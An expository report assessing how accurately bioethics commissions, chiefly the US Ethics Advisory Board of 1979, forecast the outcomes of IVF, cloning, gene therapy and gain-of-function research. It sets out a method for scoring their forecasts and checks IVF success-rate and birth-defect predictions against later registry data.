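# How well bioethics commissions judged IVF, cloning, gene therapy and gain-of-function research in advance

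## What bioethics commissions are and what they judged

A bioethics commission is a public body that advises a government on the ethics of medicine and biology, usually without power to make rules. Governments began to appoint such commissions in the 1970s, when researchers were learning to fertilise human eggs in the laboratory and splice genes. The members hear evidence for months or years and then publish a report. It normally contains a moral verdict on the new technique and predictions about whether it will injure people, whether it will work, and what it will do to families. Many of these reports are now old enough for a reader to compare the predictions with what happened.

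Congress created the first American bioethics commission mainly in response to a research scandal. *What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook‐Deegan 2017) traces the idea to hearings that Senator Walter Mondale held in the late 1960s, when in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and human cloning were still only discussed and rumoured. The heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard and the biochemist Arthur Kornberg warned Congress that moralisers would use a commission to obstruct medicine. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, thought the public had to take part in such decisions. Mondale's proposal did not pass the House. Then in 1972 a whistleblower exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men in Alabama for forty years. In 1974 Congress created the National Commission, as it became known, to protect people who take part in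 medical and behavioural research, and it dealt mainly with research abuse. Mondale's interest in future technology survived only in a single "special study", which the commission largely handed to a contractor and which Brian and Cook‐Deegan call "barely coherent". Later commissions paid more serious attention to future technology.

### Who sits on a commission, and how it works

Köhler, Reis and Saxena (2020) contacted 146 committees worldwide for *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees*, and 87 responded. The median committee had 15 members. Almost all had someone from medicine, 83% had a philosopher or ethicist, and 77% had a lawyer. Governments appointed the members of 70% of the committees. Most committees took expert technical advice and two thirds held hearings with interested parties, but only a third consulted the public. About half decided by consensus alone and a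 tenth by voting alone. The committees described themselves, so the results may make them look slightly better than they are.

The US Ethics Advisory Board judged IVF for the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW). Murray's *In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* describes a board of eleven men and two women, including doctors, lawyers, a philosopher, a professor of Christian ethics and a department-store executive. For its report, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), the board commissioned papers from scholars, held eleven public hearings around the country and received more than 2,000 letters, postcards and statements in a little over half a year.

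Commissions with similar formal structures can work very differently. Gray (1995), in *Bioethics Commissions*, compared the National Commission (1974–78) with its successor, the President's Commission (1980–83). Gray had been on the staff of the first and a long-term consultant to the second. Each had eleven members who kept their ordinary jobs and met about once a month, a full-time staff led by a lawyer, and money for hearings and studies. Congress prescribed the mix of professions for both. The National Commission had to include exactly five researchers who worked with human subjects. The President's Commission had three researchers, three people from medical practice and five from other fields, including law, ethics and the social sciences.

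The members ran the National Commission. The Secretary of HEW appointed them, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, supplied an executive director from its own ranks. Within months the members asked him to resign, because they had to judge research that NIH funded. They elected their own chair, the Harvard obstetrician Kenneth Ryan. Their first report, on fetal research, was due four months after they took office. They were deeply divided over abortion, but Gray thinks the deadline and a regular dinner on the Friday night of each two-day meeting made them a group. The staff went through the transcript of every meeting, turned the discussion into draft text and mailed it to the members ten days before the next one. Two members died, and nobody else left.

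The President's Commission relied much more on its staff. President Carter appointed Morris Abram as chair, a lawyer who had helped elect him and was an informed layman on most of the subjects. Abram hired Alexander Capron, a well-known scholar of law and medicine, as staff director. Capron recruited specialists and was the main author of several reports. Twenty-one people held the commission's eleven seats, and eight of those seats changed hands in its last year or so, as terms expired under a new president, Ronald Reagan. When Gray sent questionnaires to former members in 1993, five of eighteen from the President's Commission replied, compared with six of the nine living members of the National Commission.

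A forecast in a commission's report may be wording that every member could accept rather than anyone's best estimate. Gray judged that the members of the National Commission cared more about finding recommendations they could agree on than about reasoning rigorously. On the President's Commission, new members arrived while a report on access to health care was in draft. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Spectrum of Societal Responses* (1995), the report kept its central argument but lost many examples and much of its strong language. The President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush created in 2001, was an exception among American bodies because its first chair, Leon Kass, preferred to lay out competing moral positions instead of pressing for agreement.

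### Why the advice does not bind

Bioethics commissions make recommendations, but others decide whether to follow them. The two early American commissions came closest to having real leverage, through what lawyers called "action-forcing" authority. Capron (2017), in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, describes the rules for the President's Commission, whose staff he had run. An agency that received a recommendation had sixty days to publish it and invite comments. It then had 180 days to announce that it would comply or explain why it would not. Capron judged this power weaker than it looked, because only Congress could punish an agency that ignored the deadline, and once a commission had closed, nobody was left to complain. He calls persuasion a commission's "only true power".

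Officials have often not acted on commissions' advice. HEW never answered the National Commission's report on research with people in mental institutions. In 1988 an NIH panel voted 17 to 4 to permit research on transplanting fetal tissue, subject to safeguards, but the government kept its moratorium. The Secretary who had asked the Ethics Advisory Board for advice on IVF had left by the time its report could be acted on, and the Institute of Medicine found that no later Secretary had formally accepted or rejected it. *Ethics, Embryos and Evidence* (Hammond Browning, 2015) notes that the Warnock Committee's report became the basis of legislation in Britain, but even that committee had to wait for Parliament to act.

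Schwartz (2017), in *A Broader Bioethics*, sees the neglect as a result of the commissions' independence. The government pays for American commissions and may set their topic, but it leaves the members to reach their own conclusions, which it can ignore with few repercussions. How independent the commissions are is debatable. In *Free the National Bioethics Commission*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan complained that the Bush administration had picked the Council's chair, staff director and members to suit the president's opposition to abortion, and had settled its policy on cloning without waiting for their advice. This is a critic's interpretation, but the worry is common. In the survey by Köhler and colleagues, only 40% of committees expressed no concern about their independence.

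A president can also choose not to have a commission. France has had a standing national ethics committee since 1983, whereas recent American commissions have come and gone with the presidents who appointed them. President Obama's last met in August 2016 and, according to Bioethics Today's *Dear Mr. President*, ended in January 2017. The United States has had no presidential bioethics commission since, despite appeals for a new one. In 2022, *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, by Wolf, Charo and colleagues, urged President Biden to appoint one. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bring Back the President’s Council on Bioethics* later asked the incoming Trump administration for one modeled on the Bush council. President Trump does have a science council, which advises on strengthening American leadership in science and technology, according to the White House's *President's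 Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) page.

### The four technologies

*In vitro fertilisation* (IVF) means joining egg and sperm outside the body and transferring the embryo to a womb. The Ethics Advisory Board described the procedure of the late 1970s. Hormones made several eggs ripen in one cycle instead of the usual one. A surgeon passed a needle through the woman's navel to the ovary and drew the eggs out. Egg and sperm went into a laboratory medium, the early embryo grew for a time in a second medium, and the doctor then placed it in the womb of the woman who had supplied the egg or of another woman. A laboratory can also keep the embryo and study it instead of transferring it, so judgments about IVF were also judgments about embryo research.

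In *cloning by nuclear transfer*, researchers remove an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all its DNA, and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell from an existing animal. If the egg starts to divide as a fertilised egg would, researchers can place the embryo in a womb. Any offspring will have the donor's nuclear genes, rather like an identical twin born years later. In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Researchers can also stop at the embryo and take stem cells from it, so a commission may judge cloning to make a child differently from cloning for research.

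*Gene therapy* treats disease by changing the genes in a patient's cells. Doctors often use a disabled virus to carry a working gene into the cells, either inside the body or in a sample they then return to the patient. Newer tools edit the DNA at a chosen place. Somatic changes affect only the person treated, while germline (heritable) changes, made in eggs, sperm or early embryos, can pass to descendants. Regulators have long treated the two differently. In the early 1990s, the NIH committee that reviewed American trials considered somatic proposals but refused to consider germline ones.

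In this report, *gain-of-function research* means work that may make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Biologists also use the phrase for any change that gives an organism a new property, and most such changes are harmless. A virologist might alter chosen genes in an influenza virus, or pass the virus from animal to animal until it spreads more easily, to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. The altered virus could escape, or somebody could copy the method. Policy is still changing, and Ballotpedia's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* covers an executive order on the subject that President Trump issued in May 2025.

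### The bodies, and how early they judged

Nine bodies made the judgments that later sections check, though not all are bioethics commissions in the strict sense. The Nuffield Council in Britain is independent of government, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity is a US security board. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1975 to deal with laboratory safety. The committee turned to gene therapy only after the President's Commission published *Splicing Life*, its report on human genetic engineering, in 1982. From then on it reviewed trials one by one and advised the director of NIH.

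| Body | Dates | Technology judged | Stage it had reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Advisory Board (US) | 1977–80; report 1979 | IVF | Three births announced, none in the US |
| Warnock Committee (UK) | 1982–84 | IVF and embryo research | Six years past the first birth when it reported |
| President's Commission (US) | 1980–83; *Splicing Life* 1982 | Gene therapy, heritable change | Gene splicing in laboratories; treatment of patients a prospect |
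| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (US) | From 1975 | Gene therapy | Particular trials awaiting approval |
| Clothier Committee (UK) | 1989–92 | Gene therapy | First American trials under way |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission (US) | 1996–2001; cloning report 1997 | Human cloning | One sheep cloned from an adult cell |
| President's Council on Bioethics (US) | 2001–09; cloning report 2002 | Human cloning | Cloned animals; a company's claim of a cloned human embryo |
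| Nuffield Council on Bioethics (UK, independent) | From 1991; main report 2018 | Heritable genome editing | Edited embryos in laboratories; no announced birth |
| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (US, security board) | From 2004 | Gain-of-function research | Altered influenza viruses already made |

The Ethics Advisory Board hardly judged IVF before deployment, although such bodies are commonly said to judge technologies that early. The government had banned new grants in the field in August 1975, according to Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research*. In May 1978 the board agreed to review a single application for research money. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England that summer, and in September the Secretary of HEW asked the board to consider IVF as a whole. By the time it reported, in May 1979, its members knew of three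 apparently healthy infants conceived this way. Two were born through the work of Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe in England, whose 32 attempts at embryo transfer had led to four pregnancies, two of which miscarried.

Ministers set up the British inquiry later still, in July 1982, under the philosopher Mary Warnock, and published its report on 18 July 1984, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1984). Its task was to consider "recent and potential developments", and the recent ones were a large part of the reason for the inquiry. Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock* describes anxiety at the time that "events were moving too fast for their implications to be assimilated".

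Both committees knew that IVF could produce a living child. They did not know how often it would succeed, how many couples would want it, or how the children would fare as adults, and three infants were too few to reveal a harm that affects one child in a hundred. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission had less direct evidence about human cloning, since it had to reason from a sheep to a human being. The phrase "in advance" scarcely applies to gain-of-function research, because making the pathogen is itself the dangerous step. A committee that has already seen a birth deserves little credit for predicting that IVF can work, but more if it correctly predicted how the children would fare.

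## How to turn a commission's report into claims that can be checked

Nobody has agreed criteria for evaluating national bioethics committees, as Brian and Cook‐Deegan observe. A committee can succeed in several ways, and Gray notes that the verdict may also change with the number of years that have passed. Whether a commission's forecasts came true is a narrower question. A reader can go a long way towards answering it with a copy of the report, some later statistics and a fixed procedure:

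1. Choose the reports by a rule set down in advance.
2. Separate what the commission concluded from what its witnesses told it.
3. Sort the claims by kind.
4. For each forecast, fix the date and the evidence that would settle it.
5. Look up the evidence and give the forecast one of five scores.

The order matters. Someone who looks up the outcome first will tend to pick the reports, and the readings of them, that fit it.

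### From a report to a list of claims

A workable selection rule would be to take every report on IVF that a national advisory body published before, say, 1990. The rule can be broad or narrow as long as it does not depend on how the forecasts turned out. Within each report, the scorer should list every forecast before scoring any of them. Even with a good rule, IVF, cloning, gene therapy and gain-of-function research are all well known, so a record built from them omits the technologies that commissions worried about but that came to nothing.

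A forecast by a consultant or witness belongs under that person's name unless the commission repeats it in its conclusions. The Ethics Advisory Board's report on IVF runs to 114 pages, and the board's own conclusions fill only the last fifteen. Two long chapters on science and ethics mostly summarise papers by consultants, who disagreed with one another. Leon Kass, who later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, predicted strong demand for donor eggs and surrogate pregnancies. The philosopher Samuel Gorovitz thought demand for laboratory reproduction of any kind would be limited. Quoting one man or the other as "the commission's view" could make the board look prescient or badly wrong.

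The claims on the list fall into five kinds, and a single page of a report may contain several of them.

| Kind of claim | What it is about | Example from the 1979 report |
|---|---|---|
| Harm forecast | Physical injury that the technology will or may cause | IVF might produce more abnormal embryos than ordinary conception (some scientists, as the board reported) |
| Feasibility forecast | Whether, when and how well the technology will work, and how many people will want it | Clinics throughout the world will soon perform IVF (the board) |
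| Social forecast | Changes in people, families, markets or later practices | Donor eggs and surrogacy will weaken the family (Kass) |
| Moral verdict | Whether a use is acceptable | The loss of some embryos in helping infertile couples may be acceptable (the board) |
| Proposed rule | A limit, licence, moratorium or review procedure | Researchers should transfer embryos only for lawfully married couples (the board) |

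### Dates, evidence and scores

Many old forecasts are too loosely worded to score. This is partly why Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, found few lessons in past forecasting exercises. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast of "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by the same year is harder, because it could mean one universal vaccine or wide delivery of several ordinary ones.

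Muehlhauser allows an exception that is useful for commission reports. A scorer can still score a loose forecast if every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer. Otherwise the forecast is too vague to score. Where a commission wrote "soon", the scorer has to choose a number of years, give a reason and stick to that number.

Even a precise forecast can't be scored if nobody collected the right figures. Muehlhauser describes a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Two sources had relevant figures, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. The national IVF figures in *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), the statistical report of Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), begin in August 1991, thirteen years after the birth of Louise Brown. A scorer would need another source to check a claim about British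 success rates in 1985.

Once the tests are written down, the scorer can look up the evidence and give each forecast one of five scores. A forecast is *borne out* if the evidence agrees with it by the chosen date and *not borne out* if the evidence contradicts it. It is *undecided* if the date has not come, or if the evidence is missing or conflicting. It is *too vague to check* if reasonable people could disagree about whether the same facts make it true. It is *prevented from being tested by the advice itself* if people followed the commission's advice and so never produced the evidence.

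### What to do with a moral verdict

A scorer can test the factual premises behind a commission's verdict that a practice is acceptable, but can't use later statistics to show that the verdict itself was wrong. The Ethics Advisory Board held that some loss of embryos may be acceptable when doctors help infertile couples, and it pointed to the high rate of loss in ordinary reproduction. One study it cited estimated that 37% of fertilised eggs survive to birth. Later embryologists may revise that figure, and a large enough revision would weaken the argument, but they can't determine whether losses in nature excuse losses in a clinic.

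The scorer can also check whether later bodies kept the verdict. The board would accept research with embryo transfer only if the egg and sperm came from a lawfully married couple and the embryo went back to the wife. It gave no factual premise for this condition, so the scorer has none to test. But the condition has not lasted in Britain, where the regulator, the HFEA, licenses clinics to do what it ruled out. The HFEA counted about 3,700 single patients and 2,800 in female same-sex couples among the 53,000 people who had IVF in 2024, and about one IVF birth in five involved donor eggs, sperm or embryos. A scorer can record this change, but it doesn't show that the board was mistaken, since moral opinion can change for bad reasons as well as good ones.

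The exact words of the verdict matter too. The board found IVF research "acceptable from an ethical standpoint" and explained that it was using the phrase to mean "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted" rather than "clearly ethically right". Recording this as an endorsement of IVF would overstate the verdict.

### Errors that scorers make

Hindsight makes easy forecasts look clever. Three IVF births had already made news by May 1979, so many newspaper readers would have expected, as the board did, that clinics would soon offer the procedure. Muehlhauser recommends comparing forecasts with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of the existing trend. A commission earns credit for what it got right beyond that baseline. It also helps to have one person write the tests and another look up the results. The person writing the tests will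 know roughly how IVF turned out, but probably won't know the birth rate per embryo to the nearest ten percentage points.

People also choose examples that suit their case. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list old predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list ones that failed badly. A sceptic could cite IVF. Officials at HEW gave it little attention when they drafted research rules in 1973, partly because they thought successful embryo transfer in humans unlikely "in the near future". Louise Brown was born five years later. But this one case doesn't show how often officials were wrong, and it is unclear whether five years even counts as the near future.

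Vague warnings get more credit than they deserve. If a commission lists thirty things that might go wrong, a few of them probably will. The scorer should ask what would have contradicted each warning and count the ones that did not come true. Vague reassurances should be tested in the same way. The Ethics Advisory Board described human cloning and animal–human hybrids as "of uncertain or remote risk", and it is hard to think of any later event that would have proved this false.

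The hardest error to avoid is treating the absence of harm after a ban as evidence about the commission's forecast. Suppose a commission warns that a procedure will injure children, recommends a ban and gets one. No children are then born by the procedure, so there are none to examine. The absence of injured children doesn't show that the commission was right, as supporters of the ban may claim, or that it was wrong, as opponents may. Animal studies, or births in a country without the ban, may later provide some evidence.

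A scorer should use this label only where the commission's own advice blocked the test. In 1975 HEW required an ethics board to review each proposal for research on human IVF, but it appointed no board until September 1977, so for two years no proposal could be approved. The board eventually argued that federal involvement might help answer questions of risk and prevent abuse by encouraging well-designed studies. No Secretary acted on the report, and the claim was never properly tested. Because the government prevented the test, contrary to the general direction of the board's advice, the scorer should mark the claim "undecided".

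### The Brier score, and why it seldom applies

Where forecasters state probabilities, a scorer can use a finer measure than five labels. The best known began as a way to grade forecasts of rain. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took the probability that a forecaster had given to each possible outcome, subtracted 1 if that outcome happened or 0 if it did not, and squared the result. The Brier score is the sum of these squares, averaged over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. (Later writers often count only one of the two outcomes in a yes-or-no question, which halves the numbers.)

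Suppose that a commission gives an 80% chance that a new technique will lead to a birth within five years:

- If there is a birth, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08.
- If there is no birth, the score is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28.

Under this rule, overstating certainty worsens a commission's average score. If forecasts of this sort come true four times in five, a commission that always answers 80% will average 0.32, and one that always answers 100% will average 0.40. The score can also be compared with that of a forecaster who has no skill. In Brier's example, a set of ten forecasts scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

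Bioethics commissions hardly ever give probabilities. They use words like "may", "likely" and "remote", which Muehlhauser points out can stand for very different degrees of confidence. If a scorer decides decades later that "likely" meant 70%, the score will largely reflect that interpretation. Other figures in a report don't solve this problem. An estimate that 280,000 women need a treatment is a quantity, and a pregnancy rate is a frequency, but neither measures the commission's confidence. A Brier score also means little unless it averages many forecasts, since one lucky guess can produce an excellent score.

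### A worked example: how well IVF would work, and how many would want it

The 1979 report contains four claims about the success of IVF and the need for it. None of them has a date, so the tests in this table add one where possible.

| Claim | Who made it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics throughout the world will soon perform IVF | The board | Clinics at work in several countries within about ten years |
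| A woman who tries IVF is likely to face numerous unsuccessful procedures | The board | In later national figures, most patients would still be childless after three transfers of one embryo |
| At least 280,000 American women with blocked Fallopian tubes are unlikely to conceive by surgery alone | The report, from a consultant's figures | A survey of tubal disease in about 1979 |
| Demand for laboratory-assisted reproduction will be limited | Gorovitz, a consultant | None possible, because the claim names no amount |

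The forecast about clinics came true. According to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's release *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026), the society that collects data from American clinics began doing so in the 1980s, and 364 clinics reported for 2024. Britain already had around 19,000 IVF patients in the early 1990s. For the reasons above, the board deserves only modest credit.

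The Ethics Advisory Board had little evidence on how often IVF succeeded. It had a written summary of a talk that Edwards and Steptoe gave in London in January 1979, which reported four pregnancies (12.5%) and two births (about 6%) from 32 transfers. With only 32 attempts, two births are statistically compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 21%. The 32 attempts were probably not the whole record, because the board separately mentioned an ectopic pregnancy that the pair had reported in 1976. According to *The Evolution of In Vitro Fertilization Practices in Saudi Arabia*, which reviews the early history, the two births and two miscarriages came only after Edwards and Steptoe gave up hormone treatment in late 1977 and began to collect the single egg that a woman ripens naturally each month. If the count of 32 starts there, it leaves out years of earlier failed attempts.

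The single egg makes comparison with modern figures easier, because each early transfer would have involved one embryo and HFEA now reports births per embryo transferred. The British average was 20% in 2014 and 30% in 2024. The 2024 figure, which is provisional, is about five times the 1979 rate. In 2024 the rate ranged from 38% for patients aged 18 to 34 down to 8% at ages 43 and 44. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the patients. *Factors Associated with Failed Treatment* reviews earlier British analyses, which found that a woman's age, the length of her infertility and any previous pregnancy help to predict success. Today's patients include women with no known fertility problem who need only sperm. Among patients aged 18 to 37, the rate was 42% for female same-sex couples and 35% for opposite-sex couples.

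If each transfer succeeds with probability *p*, and earlier failures do not change the odds, the chance of at least one birth in three transfers is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. That chance is 18% at the 1979 rate, 49% at the British average for 2014 and 66% at the British average for 2024. By the test in the table, the board's warning held for about 35 years but no longer holds for the average patient. It still holds for patients aged 43 and 44, whose chance is about 22%. A fair score is therefore "borne out", with a note of when the warning stopped holding for the average patient. Doctors used to transfer several embryos at once more often, which improved the odds of each procedure but produced many more twins. Success also varies widely with age in the United States, where clinics in 2022 achieved a live birth from 43.1% of intended egg retrievals in patients under 35 and from 3.2% in those over 42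 (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2024).

The board wrote that nobody could reliably predict how many operations a couple would need or how likely they were to succeed, and it recommended animal research to improve the odds. A scorer should leave an admission of ignorance like this unscored. Treating four pregnancies in 32 transfers as a forecast that IVF would always work about one time in eight would wrongly penalize the board for missing a fivefold rise in births.

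The figure of 280,000 came from a chain of estimates by the embryologist John Biggers. He started with 60 million American women of reproductive age and assumed that 7% of couples were infertile, which gives 4.2 million. In a third of those couples, or 1.4 million, the cause was the woman's sterility. Disease of the Fallopian tubes accounted for 40% of these cases, or 560,000 women. Even the best operations to repair blocked tubes led to a full-term pregnancy in at most half of patients, which left at least 280,000 women. The report described Biggers's figures as rough upper limits on need, since some of these women would have had other disorders that IVF could not overcome. Without a good survey of tubal disease from the time, the claim is undecided.

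However, the figure was much too low as a guide to demand. It counted all the women in the country who might need IVF at one moment, and American clinics now produce more babies than that every three years. They reported 91,771 for 2022 and 95,860 for 2023, according to ASRM's *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born* (2025), and 100,158 for 2024, a total of 287,789. *Births in the United States, 2024* (Martin, Hamilton and Osterman, 2025) reports 3,628,934 births in all that year, so IVF accounted for about 2.8%. Gorovitz expected "limited" demand, but that claim is too vague to check against these numbers.

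The board had some opinion polls, but they would have made a poor baseline. In a Harris survey of 1,501 American women in August 1978, 58% of those of childbearing age said they would consider IVF. But when women were asked which they would prefer if they could not have children, 57% chose adoption and only 21% chose IVF, so a forecaster could have drawn a high or a low estimate from the same survey.

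Biggers's estimate fell short largely because doctors found new uses for IVF. He counted only the third of infertile couples in which the woman was sterile and left out the other 2.8 million. That was sensible in 1978, because conventional IVF offered little to men with few or weak sperm. It brings sperm to the egg, but a sperm still has to enter unaided. In 1992 Gianpiero Palermo's team in Belgium introduced intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), as *Bridging the Gap* recounts. In ICSI an embryologist injects a single sperm directly into the egg, so a man who produces very few can still father a child. This made IVF an option for couples Biggers had left out.

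The share of today's demand that comes from male infertility is harder to work out. In *Cohort profile*, a study of patients in Bristol, doctors used ICSI in 429 egg-collection cycles and conventional IVF in 125, so ICSI accounted for 77% of the cycles. But ASRM notes that doctors also use ICSI when the man's sperm are normal, so the share due to male infertility must be smaller. Single women and female couples, whom Biggers also left out, explain much less of the total, since opposite-sex couples made up 88% of British IVF patients in 2024. A health department that planned its clinics in 1979 around blocked Fallopian tubes would have built far too few, even if Biggers's count of blocked tubes had been correct.

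## Checking the forecasts of harm to IVF children

LeRoy Walters surveyed the work of ethicists who wrote about IVF in the 1970s for the Ethics Advisory Board, and found that they discussed the risk to the child more than any other question. In 1971 Leon Kass asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whether IVF meant "Unethical Experiments on the Unborn". The theologian Paul Ramsey attacked IVF in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* the next year, and the journal's editors called for a moratorium on human IVF research.

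Kass and Ramsey argued that nobody knew how often IVF would injure children, and they did not forecast a rate themselves. They said doctors should not begin on patients without an adequate estimate of the risk. Researchers had done little work that could provide one. By one count, laboratory fertilisation had produced fewer than 200 live rabbits, a similar number of mice and fewer than 50 rats. More animal research could in principle meet this objection, but in places both men also argued that no laboratory research could ever reveal some of the worst risks. For example, a healthy litter of mice does not show whether handling an embryo will leave a child with an intellectual disability.

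Ramsey also objected that the first attempts at IVF would foreseeably produce some deformed or disabled children. He thought it immoral to relieve infertility by such a means, and better data could not remove this objection. The ethicist Joseph Fletcher replied that no experiment on human beings can be guaranteed harmless, so this standard could stop all medical research. Robert Edwards thought the animal evidence was already good enough. Early embryos of several species had proved highly resistant to malformation, and medicine had not required primate studies before kidney transplants or the contraceptive pill. Delay would also deprive many infertile couples of their chance to have a child.

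By 1978 Kass had changed his mind about how much risk was acceptable. He told the Ethics Advisory Board that the risks to the child need only be "equivalent to or less than" those of normal procreation. He thought a stricter rule would treat infertile couples unfairly, since society lets known carriers of genetic disease have children. He still doubted that anyone had assessed the risks well enough to proceed, but his new standard can be checked against figures.

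### What the Board's experts expected

The Ethics Advisory Board's report listed four possible sources of damage to the embryo:

- Hormones that ripen several eggs at once might produce more embryos with an extra chromosome.
- Abnormal sperm might fertilise the egg, because the woman's reproductive tract normally filters many of them out.
- Several sperm might enter the egg together and give the embryo one or more extra sets of chromosomes.
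- Freezing eggs, sperm or embryos might cause mutations.

The culture medium and the transfer caused less concern. A severe injury usually kills an early embryo outright, and farmers had already bred thousands of apparently normal cattle by embryo transfer.

James Schlesselman, a statistician, argued that most embryos damaged by IVF would not survive to birth. He estimated that 40 to 50% of naturally conceived embryos have a chromosomal abnormality, and that only five to seven of every 1,000 abnormal embryos that implant survive to birth. If IVF raised the abnormal share of implanted embryos from 45% to 55%, there would be 100 more abnormal embryos per 1,000 implanted, but fewer than one more affected birth. The main result would be more miscarriages. But the report noted that subtler genetic defects might not cause miscarriage, and that the medical care that goes with IVF might help abnormal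 embryos survive.

Biggers gave the only overall figure. He said that animal studies suggested an additional 3% risk of abnormal offspring, which he thought acceptable because some couples try for a child even when told of a 25% risk of genetic disease. The comparison implies that he meant three more abnormal children in every hundred, rather than a 3% increase in a small existing risk. The report also says he believed that animal work showed no significant increase, so it is unclear how confident he was in the figure.

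The experts disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Roger Short, a reproductive biologist, wanted IVF tested like a new drug, which would require its developers to show that it was safe. He proposed fertilising human eggs and examining the embryos in the laboratory, because he thought it better to find a problem "in the test tube rather than in the long-suffering female patient". Gorovitz compared IVF to surgery, where doctors may adopt a new technique unless someone shows good reason to forbid it. Edwards accepted the drug standard and said that IVF had met it.

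Most of the experts wanted further research, but no proposal had majority support. Gene Sackett proposed a two-year trial in pigtail monkeys, which might reveal subtle effects on learning. Short thought primate research would take too long, and Barton Childs objected that animal species are far more inbred than people.

The Board concluded that the animal data neither clearly showed an increase in abnormal offspring nor ruled one out. It asked the department to consider funding more animal studies, including work on primates, and found human research designed to establish safety ethically acceptable in the meantime. The Board did not forecast harm itself, so the forecasts to check are those of the experts and the critics.

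### What registers and pooled studies found

*Short- and Long-term Health in Children Born after ART* (Kjaer and Pinborg, 2024) reports that more than ten million children have been born through IVF and related techniques. Most of the large studies it reviews compare children whose parents had fertility treatment with children conceived naturally. The fairest comparisons use singletons, children born without a twin, because twins face extra risks however they were conceived.

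Nordic researchers combined records from several countries to study more than 90,000 children born after assisted reproduction between 1988 and 2007. Of these children, 3.4% had a congenital malformation, compared with 2.9% of children conceived naturally, or one extra affected child in 200. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the odds of a malformation were 14% higher for children born after assisted reproduction, with a margin of error from 8% to 20%.

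Studies that pool results from many countries find larger gaps. Kjaer and Pinborg cite one analysis of 52 studies in which malformations were 1.8 percentage points more common among singletons born after assisted reproduction. Another, of 22 studies, found a relative increase of 41%, but it covered mostly older births and none after 2010. *Congenital anomalies observed in children conceived through assisted reproductive technology* (Bhat, Dhyani and colleagues, 2025) pooled 70 studies and found a relative increase of about 39%.

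The 39% figure is a poor guide to the effect of IVF itself. Bhat and colleagues calculated it from the number of affected children in each study, without adjusting for any differences in the parents' age and health. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain. The researchers calculated that the true effect in a comparable new setting could range from a risk 3% lower than after natural conception to one nearly twice as high. The Nordic estimate deserves more weight because it is adjusted and comes from more uniform records.

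It is less clear whether the gap is closing. *Perinatal outcome in children born after assisted reproductive technologies*, a review, reports that the Nordic gap in birth defects among singletons stayed the same from 1988 to 2007. *Trends in the incidence of major birth defects after assisted reproductive technologies*, a study of 508,421 deliveries in northern Italy, found that the odds of a birth defect were 40% higher after IVF in 2014 but 8% lower in 2020. Multiple pregnancies became less common over those years, which explains at least part of the improvement. The 2020 figure has a wide margin of error, from 31% lower to 22% higher, so it is compatible with both the Nordic result and no added risk.

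The table puts these findings on one scale. Where a study gives only a ratio, the last column applies it to the Nordic baseline of 2.9%.

| Evidence on malformations | Relative increase | Extra affected children per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic registers, 1988–2007 | 14% (adjusted odds) | 0.5 (observed) |
| 52 pooled studies, singletons | Ratio not given | 1.8 (observed) |
| 22 pooled studies, singletons | 41% | 1.2 |
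| 70 pooled studies | 39% | 1.1 |
| Northern Italy, 2014 | 40% (adjusted odds) | 1.1 |
| Northern Italy, 2020 | −8% (adjusted odds) | −0.2 |

### Who came nearest

Biggers was right to expect some increase, but his figure of three extra children per hundred was too high. It would have raised the Nordic rate from 2.9% to 5.9%, and the observed rate was 3.4%. Even the least favourable pooled estimate is well below three. Edwards, who expected little or no increase, was closer on the Nordic figures, which show a rise of half a percentage point. If the estimate of 1.8 extra children per hundred is correct, however, Biggers was closer.

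Schlesselman's forecast covered only chromosomal abnormalities, and it has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Kjaer and Pinborg describe a review of 19 studies that found no clear increase in these abnormalities after single-sperm injection (ICSI), compared with natural conception. The estimate was 29% higher odds, but the margin of error ran from 31% lower to more than double. Schlesselman deserves more credit for telling the Board that IVF patients should be compared with women who had the same history of infertility. Later researchers found that this choice can change the answer.

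The Board's list of four dangers is harder to score, because the Board claimed only that each *might* happen. ICSI partly tests the worry about abnormal sperm, since an embryologist picks the sperm, bypassing any filtering by the woman's body. In a Nordic study of 86,862 singletons, the odds of a major malformation were 7% higher after ICSI than after conventional IVF. The increase was similar whether or not the father was infertile, but hypospadias, a misplaced opening of the urethra, was more common when he was infertile. ICSI also removes the danger of several sperm entering the egg together, because the embryologist injects only one.

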